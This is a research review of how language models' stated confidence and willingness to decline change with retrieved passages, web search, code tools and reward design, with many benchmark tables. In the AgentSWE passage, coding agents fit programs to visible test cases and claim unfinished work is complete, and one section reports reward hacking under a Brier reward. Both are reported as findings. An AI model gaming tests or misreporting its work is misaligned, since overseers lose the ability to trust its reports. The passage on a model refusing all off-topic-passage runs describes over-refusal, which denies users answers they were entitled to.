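Three models declined fewer questions when given retrieved passages. The share declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this fall is desirable, since the passages answer many of the questions. Gemini's refusal to answer anything without passages also suggests that the prompt had a strong influence. The problem was that when the passages were insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining. Even when the passages were sufficient, the models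 were usually more likely to answer wrongly than to decline.

Declining every question with insufficient passages would not be a good policy either, because the leading models got between 35% and 62% of such questions right. Often they could answer without the passages. In other cases they guessed between two options, or the passages supplied one missing fact and the model's training supplied the rest.

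Joren and colleagues predicted which answers were wrong by combining the model's confidence with a label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. With the same share of questions answered, this raised accuracy by up to 10 points over confidence alone. The label could not have helped if the models' confidence had already fully reflected missing evidence. But the gain varied by model and question set, and it was zero for Gemma 27B on one difficult set.

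Partial evidence may also make a model's confidence less reliable than no evidence does. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some of the three facts needed to answer each question. Confident wording was a slightly stronger sign that an answer needed better evidence when the model had one fact than when it had none (0.656 against 0.613, where 0.5 means no relation). With only 160 questions, a difference that small could easily be chance.

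#### Later tests of declining

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found in *DeclineCraft* that models acknowledge more often that they lack an answer when they are given retrieved passages. They asked 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, with and without passages from its wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of these questions, 300 were about things that the wiki documented only after that date. On those, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without passages and 56.4% with five passages.

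Joren and colleagues counted refusals on questions that had answers, while Thakur and colleagues counted them only where the answer was missing, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Retrieved passages can make a model decline less often overall and still help it recognise when a particular answer is missing.

One question was about how much protection copper horse armour gives. The passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B pointed out that copper was missing and declined to answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, concluded from copper's absence that the item did not exist and answered that it gave 0 points of protection. The correct answer was 4.

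When models could retrieve up to two more rounds of passages, the share of correct refusals fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely rose, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then answered it after further retrieval with facts about Magma Cubes. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to how often a model correctly refused when the answer was missing.

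Retrieved text can also make some models too reluctant to answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model declined in all 147 runs when it was told to answer only from its passages and was given three that were true but off topic. Without passages, it answered about 84% of the questions correctly. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that adding a fixed set of research abstracts raised the share of questions that one Qwen model declined from 23% to 75%. Whether a model answers from memory therefore depends partly on its instructions, so refusal rates alone are a poor measure of how well it judges evidence.

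*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises an experiment in which telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) created misleading evidence by replacing the answer in one correct passage with a plausible wrong one and mixing that passage with four that contained no answer. Nothing in such a set reveals the error, so the model could detect it only if it remembered the correct answer. But people tend to use retrieval where they don't trust the model's memory.

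### Why a correction fitted before retrieval can fail

Chhikara tested whether a recalibration map fitted on answers from memory still works after a model has read documents. Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B answered 2,457 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another dataset that requires combining facts. For each question, the models gave their best answer and a confidence with no passages, then again after one, two and three batches of passages. The batches mixed passages needed for the answer with distractors that only looked useful.

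Chhikara corrected each model's stated confidence using that model's answers to 4,910 other questions, given without passages. The correction replaced each stated confidence with roughly the share of those answers at that confidence that were right. The table shows the ECE in points before and after the correction.

| Batches read | Mistral | GPT-OSS | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
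| One | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| Two | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| Three | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

The map worked very well on answers from memory and still helped after one or two batches. After three batches, all three models were better calibrated without it.

Most of the failure came from answers with very high confidence. After three batches, 2,293 of Mistral's 2,457 answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%. Their average confidence was 93.0%, but 78.9% were right, so Mistral was overconfident by 14 points. The map lowered that average to 55.7%, which made Mistral underconfident by 23 points.

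At 93% confidence, Mistral had about a 56% chance of being right when it answered from memory and about a 79% chance after it had read three batches. The model, the kinds of question and the way of asking for confidence were the same in both cases. This is unusually direct evidence that the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy depending on how a model reached its answer.

The third batch probably mattered because it usually completed the evidence. HotpotQA questions make up three quarters of the test, and each needs two supporting passages. Chhikara's procedure almost always put one of these in the first batch and the other in the third, leaving only distractors in the second. Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA fits this pattern. It was 39.1% with no passages, then 66.6%, 66.4% and 83.0% after the first, second and third batches. So the map seems to fail when the model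 has both supporting passages. If a search engine found both at once, the map might fail after a single retrieval.

#### Effects on a gate

Chhikara then simulated a system that returned an answer if confidence was at least 70% and otherwise fetched another batch of text, up to three batches. With raw confidence, Mistral nearly always answered HotpotQA questions from memory and was right 42% of the time. With corrected confidence, it answered only 56% of the questions, but 83% of those answers were right.

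With the correction, Mistral answered only 7% of MuSiQue questions, and fewer than half of those answers were right. If it had read all three batches and answered every question, it would have been right 55% of the time. The correction made the system fetch more evidence, then reject many of the correct answers it had reached using that evidence.

Confidence estimates whether the current answer is right, not whether another passage will improve it, so even a perfect map from confidence to accuracy would not show when retrieval is worthwhile. On average, an additional batch of passages turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), retrieval raised accuracy by 11.2 points on one set of medical questions, but confidence beforehand was no better than chance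 at showing which answers were wrong (AUROC 0.506). On another set, confidence was very informative (AUROC 0.891), but retrieval lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The comparison covers only three question sets, so the pattern may not be general, but it is a reason for caution about searching only when the model seems unsure.

Chhikara built the batches from the benchmarks' labels, so every needed passage eventually arrived. Open web searches are less reliable, and after a bad search the raw confidence might be the less accurate of the two.

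### When do accuracy and calibration improve together?

Retrieval can reduce the ECE just by raising accuracy, as in the earlier example of search on hard questions. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five models on TriviaQA with and without a supplied passage. They asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The last column adds the ECE to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident throughout.

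| Model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2% → 72.7% | 25.5 → 15.8 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 80% → 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.0% → 83.1% | 18.1 → 12.4 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 91% → 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.4% → 70.5% | 41.1 → 24.4 | 0.78 → 0.82 | 94% → 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.0% → 80.4% | 23.1 → 14.8 | 0.81 → 0.83 | 95% → 95% |
| GLM-4 9B | 60.5% → 75.4% | 31.5 → 16.4 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 92% → 92% |

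Average confidence seems to have hardly changed in the Gemma and GLM models. Their calibration improved because their accuracy rose towards their already high confidence. The two Qwen models became more confident as well as more accurate, so their ECE fell by only about half as much as their accuracy rose. AUROC changed little in all five models.

Noisy retrieval can have the same benefit. When Liu and colleagues compared stated confidence with and without ordinary search results, retrieval lowered the average ECE of all four models. Llama's fell from 53.8 to 45.5 points with keyword search. This is compatible with their finding that bad passages damage calibration, because that finding came from comparing noisy passages with a single correct one rather than with no passages. On StrategyQA, however, keyword search slightly raised the ECE of three of the four models. Liu and colleagues also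 cite an earlier study by Soudani and colleagues (2025), in which retrieval worsened the calibration of most other kinds of confidence.

Retrieval is therefore most likely to improve both accuracy and calibration when a model is overconfident when answering from memory and the passages supply correct answers it didn't know. If its confidence already matches its accuracy, better answers can make it underconfident. With the recalibration map, Mistral's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly before retrieval. Three batches of passages raised its accuracy from about 32% to 76%, but its ECE also rose, from 2.5 to 23 points. A large gain in accuracy is not evidence that confidence has become more reliable. When the passages are false, a model can lose accuracy while its confidence stays as high as before.

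## What happens when the AI searches the web or runs code itself?

A model with tools chooses its own searches or writes its own code, and can try again before it answers. Researchers call such a model an agent. An agent's confidence has to allow for mistakes at every step, because poor search terms can lead to a wrong answer just as a false web page can.

### Search compared with code

In a pilot study for a paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Xuan and colleagues asked whether all tools make models overconfident or only some do. Earlier benchmarks covered only web search, and found larger calibration errors in models that searched than in models that answered without searching. The researchers compared web search, an evidence tool, with a Python interpreter, a verification tool, using one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

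The model answered each question in three settings. In the first, it had no tools. In the second, it was prompted to use a tool, but its weights stayed the same. In the third, it had been trained to use the tool through reinforcement learning. The tool was search for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and code for the mathematics problems. These came from MATH-500 and from two years of AIME, a more difficult competition for American school students.

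The researchers then averaged the model's confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings. Each cell in the table lists the results with no tool, with prompting and with training, in that order.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Confidence in shared wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5 → 34.3 → 43.1 | 87.9 → 90.1 → 94.8 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7 → 22.4 → 27.4 | 85.9 → 91.1 → 96.7 |
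| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2 → 4.4 → 18.2 | 96.8 → 91.5 → 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7 → 5.8 → 19.8 | 96.8 → 90.4 → 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4 → 48.6 → 77.0 | 97.1 → 91.3 → 89.0 |

Compared with the untrained model without tools, the model trained with search was more confident in its wrong answers, and the model trained with code was less confident. Both differences were statistically significant. But confidence in wrong answers was above 85% in every case. After training with code, the model was about as confident in its wrong AIME answers as it had been in its wrong factual answers before it could search.

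Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Suppose a model uses Python to find the weekday of the Moon landing and swaps the day and the month. There is no twentieth month, so the program stops with an error that alerts the model to the problem. A web search, however, almost always returns something, whether or not it is relevant or true. The researchers suggest that the model treats getting any results as support for its answer, especially when the pages share words with the question, and that it treats the search itself as careful checking.

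Code can run without an error and still give a wrong answer, for example if the model entered the wrong year.

### Is the tool really the cause?

The pilot tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so either the tool or the type of question could explain the difference. The model's confidence in its wrong answers also started at 86–88% on factual questions but at about 97% in mathematics, which left little room for a rise.

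Training is another possible cause, because the trained search and code models were trained differently. The prompted setting avoids this problem, since the weights did not change. Confidence there still rose with search, by 2 and 5 points, and fell with code, by 5 to 6 points, though most of these changes were smaller than in the trained models.

However, prompting the model to use code also made it much less accurate. A 3-billion-parameter model probably writes many programs that fail, and the error messages might well have lowered its confidence, as the explanation predicts. It might also have been less confident because the format was unfamiliar. Comparing its confidence after code that failed and after code that ran would help to separate these possibilities.

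A more basic problem is that lower confidence in wrong answers does not necessarily mean better calibration. The selected questions leave out every question that the tool helped the model answer correctly. Subtracting accuracy from confidence in the table gives a rough estimate of overconfidence across all questions, assuming the model was about as confident in its other answers as in the shared wrong ones. For the trained models, this estimate is within about 3 points of the ECE that the researchers measured directly.

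On Natural Questions, the estimated gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 72 points without search to 56 when the model is prompted to search and 52 when it is trained to, because accuracy rises much more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the gap stays between 67 and 69 points. In mathematics, training the model to use code narrows the gap, but prompting it to use code widens the gap on all three test sets because accuracy falls more than confidence. On MATH-500, prompting widens it from 34 to 43 points.

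Search made the model more confident when it was wrong, but on one of the two question sets it also brought the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy. An overseer interested in calibration could therefore conclude that search helped on that set.

The trained code agent was still badly calibrated on hard problems. Its ECE on AIME 2024 was 69 points, compared with 53 for the trained search agent on Natural Questions. Its AUROC was 0.49, so its confidence did not help to identify which of its answers were right. On MATH-500 its ECE was only 15 points. Xuan and colleagues conclude that calibration with code remains limited by how well the model can reason about the problem. (They also trained agents specifically to state better confidence, and recommend different calibration strategies for different tools.)

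### The quality of the search

Another of their experiments shows how much a search agent's calibration depends on what it finds. The trained 3-billion-parameter agent answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a checked selection of hard factual questions. With a local search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it was right 34.8% of the time, with an ECE of 61.0 points. With a live web search service, it was right 76.2% of the time, with an ECE of 21.3 points.

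If the agent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96% with the old Wikipedia and 97% with the live web. But its answers were right about one time in three with the old Wikipedia and three times in four with the live web. The agent's AUROC was slightly lower with the live web (0.66 against 0.70), so its calibration improved because more of its answers were right, not because it judged them better.

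Larger models seem to adjust their confidence more. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 830 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find but easy to check. Every agent searched the same collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web, and people had checked the collection for the evidence needed to answer the questions. This let the researchers change only the search engine. They compared BM25, which matches keywords, with Qwen3-Embed-8B, a neural network that matches text by meaning.

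The table gives results with BM25 before each arrow and with the neural search engine after it. The last column is again an estimate of average confidence, calculated by adding accuracy and calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0 → 54.7 | 84% → 90% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5 → 9.1 | 69% → 79% |
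| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6 → 16.8 | 62% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% → 36.7% | 29.8 → 24.5 | 44% → 61% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0 → 12.8 | 38% → 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% → 33.0% | 29.3 → 21.6 | 45% → 55% |

Better search improved the calibration of five of these models and worsened that of o3. All six seem to have become more confident with better search results, which is reasonable, since they were also right more often. Accuracy rose more than confidence in the five whose calibration improved, but o3's confidence seems to have risen by about 18 points and its accuracy by 14.

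The differences between models were larger than the differences between search engines. With the keyword engine, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was three times as large. These models are all from 2025. The experiment has no condition without search, so it can't show whether searching made them more or less overconfident.

#### When search makes a model less accurate

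*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without search on 289 hard questions about information on the Chinese web. DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of the questions correctly on its own and 7.6% in DeepSeek's own search product. Its calibration error rose from 59 to 65 points with search, and the researchers concluded that search had made calibration worse.

Yet the same calculation suggests that average confidence fell, from about 82% to 73%. Search seems to have reduced the model's confidence less than its accuracy. The researchers suggest that unreliable web pages displaced correct answers the model already knew. DeepSeek's product also searched only once per question, while the most accurate products searched repeatedly.

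The questions may have put DeepSeek's search product at a disadvantage, because before testing, the researchers revised any question that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek could easily answer with search. Scoring could also have inflated the calibration errors, because the grading instructions count a missing confidence as 100%, and search products often fail to follow formatting instructions. OpenAI's Deep Research, which also searches the web, was the most accurate system, at 42.9%, and its calibration error was only 9 points. Searching therefore does not necessarily lead to large calibration errors.

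#### Do agents notice when a search has failed?

If agents treat any search as enough checking, we would expect them to often answer without having found good evidence. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, using 28,493 runs by agents built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each search result was clear and had enough information to answer the question. On a smaller sample, GPT-4.1-mini's labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels.

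The original model answered without finding evidence that was both clear and sufficient in 63% of its runs. That share fell to 51% when the prompt included worked examples and to 35% in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence.

Training therefore made agents less likely to answer without evidence, although it had made the smaller model in the pilot study more confident in its wrong answers. These results are compatible, because an agent may learn to keep searching until it finds something useful and then trust it too much. Even when the judge considered their evidence good, the trained agents were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

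### Using confidence to decide whether to search again

An overconfident agent can still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, which searched the web to answer BrowseComp questions. At most 53% of the answers with 90–94% confidence were right. But almost none of the answers with less than 70% confidence were right, and those with more than 95% confidence were right more than twice as often as answers overall.

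The researchers used this difference to save computation. An agent answered a question and stated its confidence. If its confidence was below a threshold, it started again, up to ten times. If no attempt reached the threshold, the system returned the one with the highest confidence. They set the threshold on a separate set of questions by looking for confidence levels at which accuracy was well above average, so the confidence did not need to be calibrated.

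For gpt-oss-120b, this raised accuracy from 33.8% with one attempt to 52.1% with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. Voting, which takes the most common of ten answers, reached 47.5%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 41.3% with an average of 5.7 attempts, compared with 36.7% for voting. On the Chinese questions, voting did very slightly better for DeepSeek-V3.1 but always needed ten attempts.

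*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' best accuracy on BrowseComp has since risen from 30% to over 90% in about ten months. The researchers built a harder test by using links between more than 7 million Wikipedia articles to find facts with many plausible alternatives. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 34.7% of these questions correctly. Calibration errors for the eleven models ranged from 31 to 76 points, but these figures are less exact because some models did not always state a confidence.

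Confidence was still useful on this harder test. A single attempt by DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 9% of the time. When the researchers took 16 attempts and chose the one with the highest confidence, the chosen answer was right 24.6% of the time, which was better than voting. At least one of the 16 attempts was right on 38.3% of the questions, so choosing by confidence picked a correct answer in nearly two thirds of the cases where there was one.

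Calibration also depends on which agent is searching. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 questions about Korea, giving each model the same search service and up to ten searches per question. Three models had almost the same accuracy, 30.0% to 30.7%, but their calibration errors were 18 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 27 for GLM-5.1 and 38 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 45.7%, but its calibration error was 32 points, larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. So an overseer can't apply the same correction to every agent that uses a particular search tool.

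### Searching for evidence about the future

In forecasting, the answer is a probability, and an agent can't look up the outcome online until the event is decided. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Each model forecast each question at five points between the opening and close of betting, both with and without web search at each point. The search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date, and the models did not see the market price.

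The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price:

skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the market, and a negative score means it did worse. With all five forecast dates combined, search improved every model's skill score, by 0.14 to 0.59. But search made the forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date.

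Search helped most just before betting closed, when it raised skill scores by 0.73 to 1.71. At the first forecast date, the effect ranged from −0.08 to +0.21. Search probably helped more near the end because more information about the outcome was public by then. Part of the difference may also come from the formula, which divides by the market's Brier score. That score is usually smaller near the end, when the market is more accurate, so any change in the model's score looks larger.

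The effect of search also depended on the subject. Search helped all ten models on economics and sport, but made seven worse on politics and six worse on science and technology. Without search, GPT-5.2's political forecasts were almost as good as the market's, with a skill score of −0.005. With search, its skill score fell to −0.484, which means its Brier score was 48% higher than the market's.

Each subject had only 30 questions, and the researchers gave no margins of error, so the results for individual subjects could be partly due to chance. But they show that the average effect of search can hide opposite effects in different subjects. The Brier score also can't show whether search worsened the calibration or the discrimination of the political forecasts.

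Claude Opus 4.5 did better when it made 4 to 7 searches than when it made more or fewer. The researchers point out that the difficulty of the questions may explain this more than the number of searches does, because the model chose how often to search and may have searched more on questions it found difficult.

### Finding evidence among irrelevant documents

A search agent can also work on an organisation's own files. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave leading models from six companies software tools to search and read an invented collection of financial documents, then asked them 41 questions about it. Each model answered every question three times with only the documents needed for the answer and three times with the full collection, most of which was irrelevant.

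All six models were 4 to 18 points less accurate with the full collection. The table gives Sánchez's results for the answers that two of the models gave with at least 90% confidence.

| Model | Documents | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Only those needed | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | Full collection | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Only those needed | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
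| Claude Fable 5 | Full collection | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 gave nearly every answer this much confidence in both conditions, so its confidence was of little use for finding errors. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in this range when it had only the documents it needed. It was slightly overconfident with the full collection, but that difference could easily be due to chance, because the answers come from repeated runs on the same 41 questions.

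Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers given with the full collection had a confidence of at least 80%. That figure depends heavily on the scoring. The automatic grader searched each reply for the expected answer or a listed variant, so it could reject a correct answer written in another form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When Sánchez provisionally rescored the answers, some of the apparent confident errors turned out to be correct, and the share of wrong answers with high confidence fell to about 50%. Confident errors remained common under every scoring method Sánchez tried, but their exact share is uncertain.

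### Can coding agents predict their own success?

A coding agent can read files, change them and run tests. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well such agents judge their work, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming problems. One agent wrote a patch, a set of changes intended to solve the problem. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

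The estimating agent could explore the code but not run it, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent inspects code, not when it uses a verification tool. The researchers asked for estimates before any work had begun and after the patch was finished. They also tried telling the agent to look for bugs in the finished patch before estimating.

| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate for finished patches | AUROC before work began | AUROC for finished patches | AUROC after looking for bugs |
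|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models expected at least twice as many patches to work as did. Seeing the finished patch didn't help them tell good patches from bad ones and may have made them slightly worse at it, though the differences are too small to be sure with 100 tasks. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from what is difficult about the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required an exact setting name that it could not look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

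The researchers also asked Claude for estimates while it was working. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. This cut its ECE from 31 to 21 points, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the lower ECE did not mean that Claude was getting better at judging how well it was doing.

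Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence, cutting the ECE from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. Mei and colleagues had found a similar benefit when models looked for flaws in their own reasoning, but had not measured whether those flaws were real. In this experiment, GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for correct patches and 12 for incorrect ones, so it had only become more cautious. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests they found some real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant.

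A recalibration map cut GPT's expected calibration error to 1 point, much lower than with the bug-hunting prompt. But a map can't improve how the estimates rank the patches, and GPT's estimates ranked them poorly, so an overseer still wouldn't know which patches to accept.

Asking several models didn't solve the problem. Before any work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

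### What is a passing test worth?

An agent that runs tests has better evidence than one that only reads code. How much better depends on how often incorrect patches pass. Suppose 35% of an agent's patches are correct, and 95% of the correct ones pass its tests. If 40% of the incorrect patches also pass, the chance that a passing patch is correct is:

(0.35 × 0.95) / (0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.40) ≈ 56%

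If only 5% of the incorrect patches pass, the chance that a passing patch is correct is about 91%. The test result is equally definite in both cases, but it justifies very different levels of confidence.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied passing tests in about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks. They recorded each version of the agent's patch and later checked it with tests the agent never saw. They counted an agent as having passed its own tests if it ran some of the project's tests after making changes and the output showed passes and no failures.

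Yang and colleagues point out that a patch that passes these tests may still fail the hidden ones. The project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour the agent was supposed to add. In that case, passing them can show that the patch has not broken the old behaviour, but it gives little evidence that the new behaviour is correct.

Agents often kept working after their patch passed. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests and tidying up. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, it then submitted the same patch in 80–87% of these runs. More tests can't improve an unchanged patch, though they could reveal a fault.

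The researchers tested a rule that submitted a patch once it had passed twice without changing. In a planned repeat, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1 percentage point, although the data could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. If an agent grows more confident with each further pass, most of that extra confidence is probably unjustified, since the extra work rarely changed the outcome. The study measured whether patches were correct, not how confident agents said they were, so it can't show whether their confidence grows this way.

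How often a model changes its patch after a pass also depends on the surrounding program. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate program, the same model did so in 40% of the runs that a stopping rule would have ended, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping early reduced the share of tasks solved by 2.8 percentage points in SWE-agent and by 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early helped.

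An agent can also write its program to suit the tests it can see. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. The coding agents could try their work on a few example cases, and the researchers then tested it on hidden cases covering the full requirements. None of the coding agents came close to meeting the requirements. Common failures included programs that worked only on the visible cases, code that looked complete but did very little when it ran, and unsupported claims that the work was finished. In the earlier calculation, fitting a program to the visible cases would raise the share of incorrect programs that pass, so a pass on those cases would justify less confidence than a pass on tests the agent had not seen.

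## Can training make confidence reliable whatever the method?

A recalibration map corrects a model's confidence without changing the model, and it can fail when the method changes, as Chhikara found when models read more passages. Developers could instead train the model to state accurate confidence, hoping it learns to judge its answers however it reaches them.

### Why ordinary training encourages confident guessing

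Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.2 and "I don't know" gets 0, so the model learns to guess. The reward is also the same whether the model states 20% or 99% confidence, so it doesn't discourage overconfidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model this way on HotpotQA questions with supplied passages. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. But the model gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

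They then subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to the Brier score of the single answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated at 90% now earns 0 − 0.9² = −0.81, while the same answer stated at 20% earns 0 − 0.2² = −0.04.

| | Stated at 90% | Stated at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.36 |
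| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.04 |

Always stating low confidence would avoid the large penalty, but it would also lose most of the reward for right answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is:

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.45 if the model states 90% and 0.04 if it states 20%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

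Other penalties can lack this last property. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. An honest 20% guess loses about 0.30 on average under this penalty, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence loses nothing. Damani and colleagues tested this by showing a model up to five random draws from five options and having it predict the next one. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time. With the Brier penalty, it made real predictions, 34.4% of them right, with an ECE of 2 points. The logarithmic penalty caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, so the danger seems to depend on the questions and the model. Removing the reward for right answers was worse. A model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier penalty alone ended up perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gave empty or trivial answers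 at 0% confidence.

With the combined reward, the ECE on HotpotQA was 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary training. AUROC was 0.69, and accuracy was 62.1%, less than a point below that of the ordinarily trained model. The prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward. Adding that analysis to the ordinarily trained model cut its ECE only to 34 points, while the model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 9 points without the analysis.

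### Keeping a search agent from giving up

The combined reward has a weakness that matters more for agents. A right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer at 0%. When a real attempt has only a 10% chance of success, an agent that honestly reports 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 it would earn by giving up. The attempt is still better in theory, but the randomness of training can easily hide such a small difference.

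Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study compared search with code, designed a reward that keeps every right answer above every wrong one:

right answer: 1 + a × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −b × q²

The weights a and b are positive, so a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If both weights are 1, this is the Brier reward with an extra point for each right answer. The attempt with a 10% chance of success now earns 0.11 on average instead of 0.01. Reporting confidence honestly still earns the most on average, provided the two weights are equal.

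The table compares four versions of their 3-billion-parameter search agent on Natural Questions.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 52.8 | 0.60 |
| Plain Brier reward | 22.3% | 9.1 | 0.94 |
| Brier penalty cut to a third | 44.5% | 30.7 | 0.68 |
| Right answers always above wrong ones | 45.5% | 30.3 | 0.70 |

The plain Brier reward produced by far the best calibration, but it nearly halved accuracy. Xuan and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Their reward preserved accuracy but left an ECE of 30 points. Cutting the Brier penalty to a third did almost as well as their reward.

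Judging by their Brier scores, both agents may have learned to state only 0% or 100% confidence. A model that does this has a Brier score equal to its ECE, and on this question set the two figures match to three decimal places for both the plain Brier reward and the researchers' own. If they did, the table's figures imply that the agent with the plain Brier reward stated 0% on about 69% of the questions and 100% on the rest, of which it got about 71% right. The agent with the researchers' reward would have stated 100% on about half the questions and been right on about 65% of those. Either agent's stated confidence would then be useful for ranking answers, but an overseer could not read it as the probability that an answer was right.

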